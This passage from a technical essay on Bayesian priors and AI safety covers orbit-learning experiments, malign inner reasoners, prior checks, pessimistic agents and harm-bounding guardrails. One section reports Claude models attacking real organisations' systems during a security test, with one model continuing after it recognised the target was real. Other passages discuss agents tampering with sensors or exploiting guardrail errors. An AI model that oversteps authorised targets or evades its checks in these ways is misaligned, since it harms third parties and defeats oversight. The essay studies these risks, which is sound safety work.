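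Finer bins make the map harder to learn. In a simplified test, Liu and colleagues found that learning an equally good map took about 2.2 times as much data when they doubled the number of bins. They got better predictions by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to past positions during training, which made it less sensitive to errors in its own earlier predictions.

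Even then, the network didn't favour Newton's account. With 100 past positions available, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. For short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

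$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a_t ,$$

where $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network that already has the last two positions needs only the acceleration to complete the prediction.

The training data couldn't determine whether a network learned Kepler's account or Newton's. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, planets didn't pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses and timing rules predicted every orbit as well as Newton's law did. The two accounts would give different predictions if a second planet came close enough to disturb the first, or if someone fired a rocket engine. Only the inductive bias determines which account a network learns from such data. Liu and colleagues changed that bias by changing how much of the past the network could see.

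Their success is limited. The strength of the sun's pull was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also measured what they could read from the network's internal activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network behaves on new tasks, and a network can contain a quantity without using it to generalise. Finally, Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The network with the longer memory, which fits ellipses, made more accurate forecasts, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would have picked it.

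### A better reasoner inside the network

In 2020 Paul Christiano argued that a neural network's prior is worse than a person's, and that this could be a safety problem as well as a waste of data. People interpret new evidence using logic, causal reasoning and the knowledge that they exist, none of which an untrained network has. Training might produce a reasoner inside the network with a better prior than the network's, because such a reasoner would predict the data better. The network would then generalise as the reasoner does, and a reasoner with aims of its own could behave like the malign hypotheses described in the previous section.

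Whether this happens depends partly on how much longer the reasoner's description is than that of a collection of simpler rules, and on how much better it predicts. Suppose it takes 10,000 more bits to specify and improves predictions by 0.01 bits per observation. The improvement offsets the extra length after a million observations. A large training run has far more than that, so even a tiny improvement could be enough for an ideal Bayesian learner to favor the reasoner. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the reasoner by small steps, and we can't tell whether it can from the number of bits.

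The orbit experiments support Christiano's premise about priors, at least for the network tested. After training on 20 billion symbols, it still didn't generalise about force as a physicist would. But Liu and colleagues got better results with modest changes to the design, so the quality of a network's prior isn't fixed. The no-free-lunch theorems also imply that a person's prior can't be better than a network's for every kind of data.

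The claim that training finds a better reasoner has less support. Vafa and colleagues found what look like narrow rules of thumb, but that isn't strong evidence against Christiano, because a reasoner that knew Newton's law would have predicted those orbits no better than one that fitted ellipses. Large language models are more relevant because they can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt while their parameters stay the same. Training has therefore given them a second way of learning, with its own inductive bias. The force test with three language models relied on this ability. It shows that a learner can arise inside a network, but it gives no sign that such a learner has aims.

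Christiano thought it unclear how serious the problem would be in practice, and he preferred to address it by giving the system a better prior from the start. The experiments also point to a simpler danger, which is that a network can generalise in ways nobody would endorse even if it contains no reasoner, as the formulas for gravity show.

### When models take real systems for a simulation

A mistaken belief about the situation can also lead a trained system to do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, which the company makes, broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. For much of the exercise, they believed the real systems were part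 of the simulation. Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target was only weak evidence against that belief. One model, Mythos 5, considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but then treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged and never revisited that conclusion. This looks like a prior strong enough to make the model read neutral evidence as support. Yet the prompt was false evidence from a source the models had reason to trust, so even a learner with a good prior might have started out wrong. A false belief that the systems were simulated also doesn't explain everything, because an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic attributes this to an assumption that the real company was part of the exercise, but reports that the model reasoned this way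 in only two of the runs. A third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. These were separate incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they can't show how much of the behaviour came from a prior and how much from the false prompt, the lack of stated limits on where to look, or a trained tendency to finish the task.

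## How to judge whether a prior is adequate

A false belief can be harmless, and a nearly correct one can lead to disaster, so it makes sense to judge a prior by the decisions that depend on it. A prior $P$ is adequate for a decision if a learner that acts on it causes no more harm than people can tolerate, in any world that might be the actual one:

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[\text{loss when the learner acts on }P\big]\;\le\;\ell\qquad\text{for every world }\mu\text{ in }W.$$

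Here $W$ is the set of worlds that might be actual, and $\ell$ is the largest expected loss people will accept. If $W$ contained every conceivable world, few useful priors would pass, for the reasons behind the no-free-lunch theorems. So someone has to decide which worlds to include in $W$, and others can dispute that choice.

Past data often can't show whether a prior is adequate. Suppose an act gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 10,000 if it isn't. Two world models, "safe" and "not safe", give the same probability to everything observed so far, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. If a learner gives "not safe" a probability of $p$, the act has an expected value of $(1-p)-10{,}000p$. A learner with $p$ at 1 in 1,000 calculates a value of about −9 and holds back. A learner with $p$ at 1 in 100,000 calculates about +0.9 and goes ahead. The break-even point is 1 in 10,001,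 which corresponds to a prior penalty of about 13.3 bits on "not safe". More data won't bring the two learners closer together if both models give it the same probability.

If the act could lose only 10, both learners would go ahead, and the hundredfold difference between their priors wouldn't matter. If it could lose 10,000, the bolder learner's prior is inadequate, provided that "not safe" belongs in $W$ and nobody can tolerate the loss. The more cautious learner would at most miss a gain of 1.

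### Simulating data from the prior

The easiest check needs no observed data. A statistician draws parameters from the prior, simulates datasets from them, and judges whether they resemble data that could really occur. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends setting thresholds beforehand that few simulated results should fall beyond.

Simulating from a prior exposes assumptions that are hard to see in its formula. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how often a type of pump fails and gives the natural logarithm of the odds of failure a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In about 65% of simulations, the failure rate is below 1% or above 99%, so the prior favours pumps that almost never fail or almost always do, even though its wide spread makes it look neutral.

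*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) says the simulations should include some extreme but plausible datasets. This is essential where errors are dangerous, because an engineer who narrows the prior until no simulated pump explodes may have removed the most important case.

A model can produce reasonable simulations and still be wrong. *Against Arianism 3* (2019) describes a model of how many times people at different levels of drunkenness pumped up a balloon. Tighter priors brought the simulated average down to a sensible 10 pumps but barely changed the conclusions about drunkenness. The model left out that the balloon sometimes popped, so it couldn't have generated the real data. Simulation also wouldn't help with the act above, because "safe" and "not safe" produce the same data until someone acts.

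### Comparing predictions with the data

After collecting data, a statistician can check whether they are surprising under the model as a whole. George Box (1982) argued that science alternates between estimation, which Bayes' rule handles completely, and model criticism, which includes this check and needs a different justification because using Bayes' rule requires assuming the model.

The US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), in its guidance on testing equipment, recommends a check that Box (1980) proposed in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. The check addresses the complaint that a suitable prior can make a system's acceptance inevitable. For example, suppose a prior counts as much as 1,000 earlier trials with 990 successes, and the buyer accepts any system with an estimated success rate above 95%. After 20 new trials, all failures, the estimate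 is still 97%. Box's check calculates how probable such results were under the prior. Even five or more failures in 20 trials had a probability of only about three in a million, so the check would flag this prior even if far fewer than 20 trials failed.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend simulating new datasets from the fitted model, using parameters drawn from the posterior. The statistician picks a feature $T$ of the data, such as the largest value, and calculates

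$$\Pr\big(T(\text{simulated data})>T(\text{real data})\mid\text{real data}\big).$$

A very small probability means that the model rarely produces data as extreme as the real data. In one of their own projects, on voting in US states, they first used a model in which income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs showed that this model fitted the survey data badly. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor people's votes differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

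Gelman and Shalizi stress that passing a check means little unless a faulty model would probably have failed it. The pump described earlier, which fails on about one day in 1,000, has about a 90% chance of running for 100 days without a failure, so the model that put the chance of failure at one in a million will usually pass a 100-day check. The engineer would need about 3,000 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

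The probability a prior gives to rare extremes is hard to check against data. Under a bell curve, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 2 in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give it a probability of 1 in 36, which is 14 million times greater. A distribution that extreme would soon be obvious from the data, but one that resembles a bell curve in the middle and has somewhat heavier tails might not be.

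According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), there is no general way to choose which checks to run, but a few direct checks protect against gross errors. No check of fit is enough for a learner that chooses its own evidence, because the overconfident agent described earlier would pass such a check even with an infinite record.

### Conflict between the prior and the data

A model can fail because its prior is in the wrong place, even if the rest of the model is sound. Suppose an engineer's prior for a quantity is centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A gauge whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1 then reads 5. Under the prior, a reading at least this far from 0 had a probability of about 1 in 2,500, which is strong evidence that the prior conflicts with the reading. A check based on the posterior gives much weaker evidence, because the reading has already pulled the engineer's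 estimate up to 2.5. A new reading at least 2.5 away from that estimate, as 5 is, has a probability of about 4%.

*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compares how far the beliefs moved with how far the prior implied they would move. For the gauge, this method gives the same 1 in 2,500. Michael Evans's *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews* recommends checking the model before the prior. The gauge model passes because a reading of 5 is unsurprising if the true value is near 5, so the prior is at fault.

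These tests need data that can distinguish between the hypotheses. "Safe" and "not safe" both predict the past record, so neither the bold prior nor the cautious one conflicts with it.

### Varying the prior

A more direct approach is to change the prior and see whether the conclusion changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) does this by raising the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1. A power below 1 weakens the prior and a power above 1 strengthens it. The paper does the same to the likelihood, which is like having less or more data. Usually, neither change requires refitting the model, because the computer can reweight the parameter values it has already drawn. For a change in the prior, a draw $\theta$ gets the weight $P(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$.

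The table shows the engineer's estimate after the gauge reading of 5. It uses larger changes than Kallioinen and colleagues do, to make the pattern clear.

| Power | Estimate if only the prior changes | Estimate if only the likelihood changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

If the estimate depends on both the prior and the likelihood, and they pull it in opposite directions, this indicates that they conflict. If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate. If the prior matters much more than the likelihood, the data provide little information about the question. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects an event in about 1 case in 1,000 and observes none in 100 cases. With a standard prior centred on 1 in 1,000, the estimate only falls to 1 in 1,100. With the same data, someone who started at 1 in 100 would end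 at 1 in 200.

Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, giving every coefficient the same prior, and the results looked reasonable. Power-scaling revealed a conflict between the prior and the data for wrist size. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the wrist coefficient had to be larger in magnitude than the prior made likely. With priors scaled to each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the conflict disappeared. They caution against repeatedly adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop.

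Power-scaling can show that the decision about the dangerous act is fragile. The bolder learner gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 for "safe". Raising its prior to the power 0.8 reduces the odds to 10,000 to 1, where the act's expected value is zero. But a more dogmatic prior looks more robust, because odds of 10 billion to 1 fall only to 100 million to 1 and the learner still goes ahead. If "not safe" starts with a probability of zero, it stays there whatever the power. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't show which prior is right.

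### Testing where the models disagree

An experiment can settle whether the act is safe if "safe" and "not safe" predict different results. Suppose a test raises an alarm 1% of the time if the act is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the act is unsafe by 90, and the absence of an alarm divides them by 9.9. The table gives the act's expected value for each learner.

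| Evidence | Prior of 1 in 1,000 for "not safe" | Prior of 1 in 100,000 for "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | −9.0 | +0.90 |
| One test, no alarm | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Two tests, no alarm | +0.90 | +0.999 |
| One test, alarm | −826 | −8.0 |

Both learners go ahead after two tests without an alarm, and both hold back after a single alarm. So two well-chosen tests can bring the learners to the same decision, which unlimited ordinary data cannot do.

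The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If a hidden fault keeps the alarm from sounding, repeating the test adds no evidence. A model in which the danger begins only when testing ends also predicts that every test will be clean, so clean results can't distinguish it from a model with no danger. Someone also has to think of a model that predicts danger before designing a test for it, and for some acts the only informative test is to carry them out.

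### How much a tiny change can matter

Diaconis and Freedman calculated the derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior, which measures how strongly the posterior responds to the most influential small change in the prior. Its size is ordinarily

$$\frac{\text{largest likelihood of any hypothesis}}{\text{average likelihood under the prior}}.$$

For a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, this ratio is about 8 after 100 evenly split tosses and 80 after 10,000. So if the learner had put an extra thousandth of its prior on exactly 1/2, that value would have a posterior probability of about 7% after 10,000 tosses. The posterior becomes more sensitive to this change as data accumulate, but the change is harmless because the learner would already expect a bias very close to 1/2 without it.

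The ratio for "safe" and "not safe" is 1, the lowest possible, because both have the same likelihood. Yet moving a thousandth of the prior probability to "not safe" lowers the act's expected value by 10. A general measure of sensitivity can therefore be misleading about how much a particular decision depends on the prior.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved more alarming results in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They measure distance by the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For most standard models of continuous quantities, arbitrarily small changes by this measure can move the posterior estimate anywhere in the range the model allows, if the observations are precise enough. Collecting more observations doesn't prevent this.

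In their example, a learner wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, at 1/2. A parameter $\theta$, with a uniform prior, moves the distribution from near 0 to near 1. The original model gives an estimate of 1/2. The altered model is almost identical, but for every $\theta$ below 0.999 it has a narrow notch at 1/2, where the density is a billion times lower. The observation is therefore extremely improbable unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999. The posterior odds in favour of those values are more than 1,000 to 1, and the estimate is close to 1. A similar notch for high values of $\theta$ instead would bring the estimate close to 0.

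Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but object that the altered models depend on the data. Nobody would know where to put the notches without seeing the observations, or believe in them afterwards. In one example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give a reasonable estimate of 0.26. Notches can push the estimate close to 1, but only by leaving hypotheses that give four observations that low a probability of about $10^{-38}$. Evans adds that real measurements have limited precision and that the set of priors is too large to be informative.

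Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also argue that learning and robustness conflict. Suppose the prior estimate of some probability can be at most 1/2, and the models may give the data a probability up to $\alpha$ times higher or lower than a reference value. In their example, the highest possible posterior estimate is

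$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the limit stays at 1/2, but the learner can't learn because every model gives the data the same probability. The limit is 0.8 when $\alpha=2$ and 0.99 when $\alpha=10$. Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and suggest that coarser models may be safer for continuous quantities.

The critics seem right about ordinary statistical work. Describing notches at four observations to three decimal places takes about 40 bits, so a complexity-penalising prior fixed in advance would give such a model very little weight. But such a prior doesn't help with the dangerous act, because "not safe" isn't tailored to past observations, and a sensible person could give it a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

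### Whose standard?

Statisticians disagree about what makes a prior good. Subjectivists hold that a prior expresses someone's beliefs and mainly needs to be coherent. The reversed learner in the first section, which became more confident of a 0 each time it saw a 1, meets that requirement. In *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing*, Gelman and Robert (2012) criticize Bayesians who refuse to check their models on the grounds that all models are subjective. Gelman and Shalizi go further and deny that most priors express beliefs. Few statisticians think any of their models is exactly true, so a prior that expressed their beliefs would give the whole class a probability of zero. Gelman and Shalizi instead treat the prior as an assumption to test along with the rest of the model. Subjectivists are still right that the dangerous act requires judgement, which testing against the past record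 can't replace, but a sincere belief that the act is safe won't prevent harm if it is false.

Objective Bayesians look for a prior that anyone with the same information should adopt. The physicist E. T. Jaynes was a leading advocate of this search, which Gelman and Shalizi say has an "uninspiring track record". One rule that looks neutral gives every possibility the same probability, but the resulting prior depends on how the learner describes the possibilities, as in the problem of grue emeralds. If the possibilities are "safe" and "not safe", the learner gives danger a probability of 1/2 and holds back. If it instead lists a million ways the machine could behave, only one of them dangerous, it gives danger a probability of one in a million and goes ahead.

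Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it errs in each possible world. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, says that in problems with very many unknowns, people must choose between such guarantees and priors that express their beliefs. The frequentist standard is close to the definition of adequacy above. Since the data look the same in the safe and dangerous worlds, any rule permits the act with the same probability $q$ in both. The expected result is $+q$ in the safe world and $-10{,}000q$ in the dangerous one. No rule avoids this trade-off, so someone must still decide whether to take the dangerous world into account.

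Paul Christiano argues that a system's prior should be good enough that no reasoner the system can learn would predictably do better. This standard follows from his worry, described in the previous section, that training may produce a reasoner with a better prior than the network's. Even a universal prior can fail the standard, because a good reasoner may do much better on limited data.

Researchers can test only part of this, by comparing the system with candidate reasoners on questions whose answers they have withheld. Christiano judges "better" by the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which nobody can write down. Two reasoners may also do equally well on every question that people can check but disagree about the dangerous act. And a system could pass only because it can't learn anything better, which would not be a reason to trust it with a reactor.

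### Questions for a dangerous decision

An assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute before judging a particular decision, but should be able to answer these questions:

- What is the worst plausible result, and how probable must it be before the act is no longer worthwhile? In the example, the answer is 1 in 10,001.
- Which world models predict that result, and does the prior give all of them some weight?
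- How much of the learner's confidence comes from evidence that distinguishes those models from the safe ones? If none does, who chose the prior odds, and why?
- If the act were dangerous, how likely is it that the checks so far would have shown it?
- Would the decision change under a prior that another well-informed person holds?
- Can anyone run a test on which the models disagree without risking the harm itself?

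## Ways to limit the harm a bad prior can do

In the previous section, one learner put the chance that an act was dangerous at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000, and ordinary data couldn't show which was right. Researchers have proposed several ways to act safely in this position. Some make the learner more cautious with the prior it has, and others change the prior.

### Preparing for the worst of several priors

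The simplest proposal is to keep both priors, along with everything between them. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the name "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs and includes every blend of its members. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Peter Walley built a general theory of probability around such sets. Robust Bayesian decision rules typically judge each action by its expected value under the member of the set $\kappa$ that is worst for it:

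$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{P\in\kappa}\;\mathbb E_P[\text{value of }a].$$

If the set runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the dangerous act has a worst-case value of about −9, so the learner holds back, which is worth 0. It can still learn from the test described earlier. Two clean results raise the worst case to +0.90, and the learner then goes ahead.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Vanessa Kosoy illustrates the case for credal sets with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and nobody knows the proportions in the other. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this, since it would have to give both red and black a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. A credal set can explain it by letting the probability of red range from 40% to 60%. A ticket that pays £100 if red is drawn from the unknown urn then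 has a worst-case expected value of £40, as does the same ticket for black. Either ticket is worth £50 with the known urn.

The rule can make the learner too cautious. If the set includes every probability of danger from 0 to 1, the learner will never act, whatever the evidence, because the probability that starts at 1 stays there. Someone therefore has to choose the limits of the set, which raises the same disputes as choosing a prior. The rule also helps little when every option, including doing nothing, has a disastrous worst case.

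Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, applies the idea to individual hypotheses. Each hypothesis can be a set of distributions that describes only part of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives an example in which a hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each situation. If the learner takes that action, the hypothesis predicts only that the reward plus a number for the value of the next situation will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about the other actions, so it can be true in many different worlds. This helps with misspecification, since a learner with no exact model of the world may still have a true hypothesis.

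Worst-case reasoning can make a learner abandon its own plans. Suppose a light comes on with probability 1/2, and the learner then decides whether to run a machine.

| | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the light stays off | 20 | 0 | |
| Gain from running the machine if the light is on | −10 | 2 | |
| Value of the plan to run it | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the plan not to run it | 10 | 0 | 0 |

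The learner plans to run the machine. Once the light comes on, the 20 it might have gained no longer counts, so the worst case for running the machine is −10 and the learner abandons the plan. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses prevent this by carrying an offset as well as probabilities, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. Here the offset for world A is 10, half of the 20, which keeps the comparison as it was when the learner made its plan. The learner now sticks to its plan, but it isn't safer at that moment, because it loses 10 if world A is real.

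The theorems in this field limit regret, the learner's total shortfall against a benchmark. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* uses the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as its benchmark, which it notes is easier to match than the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.7 per step and 0.9 is possible, a learner that earns 0.7 has no regret. A vague hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less reward.

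### Pessimism about the leading models

Regret bounds can't hold in every environment, because a learner may fall into a trap before it knows how to avoid it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) make this point in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* and design an agent for worlds with traps. At each step the agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the top ones for their combined probability to exceed $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.

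Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it can also ask a mentor to choose an action for it. It decides when to ask using a form of Thompson sampling. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to 0.

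Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program within set limits can recognise. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses a punishing world like the one that kept AIXI on a bad policy. This world copies the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0, and $c_E$ is its prior probability divided by that of the true world. The two predict the same data until $E$ happens, so their odds don't change. If $\beta$ is high enough, the punishing world is always among the leading models, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

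Suppose $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 1 in 1,000. If the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure, they need $1-\beta$ to be at most 1 in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions, so that the true world gains weight. If its weight reaches 1/2, $1-\beta$ can be 500 times larger. But the mentor period doesn't change $c_E$, because the mentor's actions don't distinguish the true world from its punishing copy.

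The theorem is attractive because the designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. But the agent avoids good events that have never happened before as well as bad ones. The theorem also covers only the action that completes the event, so the agent could still bring a boiler close to bursting and the mentor could unknowingly take the last step. Nobody can run the agent with a rich class of models, and the theorem doesn't hold if the true world isn't in the class.

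A pessimistic agent still pursues reward, so it won't always behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, heads is chosen more than half the time in the long run. That is harmless here, but some people would prefer a machine that did only what its mentor does.

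### Asking for help when models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) remove the reward. Their learner has a prior over the possible policies of a human demonstrator. It considers a policy only if the policy's posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that policy and all more probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator.

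Suppose two policies remain. One goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the other goes each way with probability 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3 and asks with 0.2. If one policy always went left and the other always went right, the imitator would ask every time.

The chance that the demonstrator's true policy ever drops out of serious consideration is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior probability. As long as it stays in, the imitator never picks an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also bound the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, by

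$$\frac{\text{number of actions}}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Since this is finite, the imitator asks less and less often.

The imitator was tested on an invented travel agency whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations they receive don't follow the right pattern. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators and used an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

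The theory guarantees far less than this result shows. If all the candidate demonstrators start with equal weight, the true one has at most a 1 in 190 million chance of dropping out, but the bound on how often the learner asks for help is about $2\times10^{50}$. Another theorem limits the probability of events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. With these numbers, its bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-6\times10^{16}}$, so it guarantees nothing about ordinary accidents.

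Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The class must contain the demonstrator's policy, which is often unrealistic, and $\alpha$ must be well below that policy's prior weight, which nobody knows. Watching the demonstrator for a while first can help by raising this weight. If half the weight is on policies that confidently predict a wrong action, one observation roughly doubles the weight of the true policy. But if each rival policy disagrees with the true one at only a single moment, different for each rival, as with the pump models whose law changes on day T, each observation barely raises the true policy's weight.

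### Bounding the probability of harm

People can add a guardrail that blocks a learner's riskiest choices without changing how the learner chooses. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how such a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the act causes harm | Product |
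|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 |

The products add up to 0.0077, so a guardrail that averages over the theories estimates the risk at 0.77%. If the limit is 1%, it permits the act, even though the real risk is 50% if theory C is true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true probability of harm is, after enough data, no higher than the one given by the theory with the largest product. In the table that theory is C, so the guardrail uses 50% and refuses the act. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data, so it doesn't cover the choice between "safe" and "not safe".

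A second bound applies even when observations depend on each other in any way and when different theories predict the same data. This bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory that passes the imitator's test. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at every step.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and the designers want 95% confidence. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. C passes the test because its posterior is 0.01 times the total, so the bound is 50%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, C would drop out and the bound would fall to 2%, but the theorem would guarantee that bound with less than 50% confidence.

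The bolder of the two learners gives "not safe" a prior of 1 in 100,000. If "not safe" is true, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 2 million for 95% confidence. Any theory with a posterior above that level, however absurd, could then block an act. The designers can avoid this much caution only by assuming that the truth has a higher prior.

Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With an $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the guardrail that simply averages. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because taking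 that risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The bound does help with one kind of strange model. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether the sensors record it. Their predictions agree as long as the sensors work, so data from working sensors can't show which theory is right. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the sensors also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

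Bengio and colleagues list several problems that must be solved before the theorem can be turned into a working guardrail, including how to estimate the posterior, how to search for the plausible theory that predicts the greatest risk of harm while the system is running, and how to correct for errors in a learned estimate. An agent that chooses the actions might also learn to find those errors.

### Scientist AI

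Bengio's later work focuses on the system that estimates the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scientist AI, which the non-profit LawZero is developing. Its central part is a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true and has no goals of its own. A guardrail withholds a prediction if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

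Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and the predictor must treat the truth of X as one possible explanation of the claim. This addresses the problem of the reporter that answers as a human judge would. Second, the training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions.

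The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in a group. If the fraction is one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the bound on the fraction after training is one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

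The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues expect them to be, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such coordination. They admit that nobody can compute either quantity in practice. Researchers could refute this expectation by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

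The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by the true risk. If the posterior gives "not safe" a probability of 1 in 100,000, a predictor that reports this figure is honest, even if the act is unsafe. The paper does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from a prior built to cause harm. It also separately assumes that the guardrail would be safe if it used the exact posterior. The 2024 bounds limited the true risk when the true theory had enough prior weight, whereas the 2026 theorem drops that condition but no longer limits the true risk.

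*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. This seems right, because an independent check could catch an error in the posterior that an honest predictor would repeat.

### Penalties for time and memory

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that divides a program's weight by roughly its running time, so each doubling of the time halves the weight, a penalty of one bit. A program that needs $10^{120}$ steps has an extra penalty of about 399 bits. This would greatly reduce the weight of malign hypotheses that simulate a whole universe.

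The main objection is that the real universe may take just as much computation to simulate, so the penalty would apply to the true hypothesis too. Enough evidence could overcome a 399-bit penalty, but no amount of evidence could overcome a strict time limit. Another problem is that a fast predictor with aims of its own would escape the penalty.

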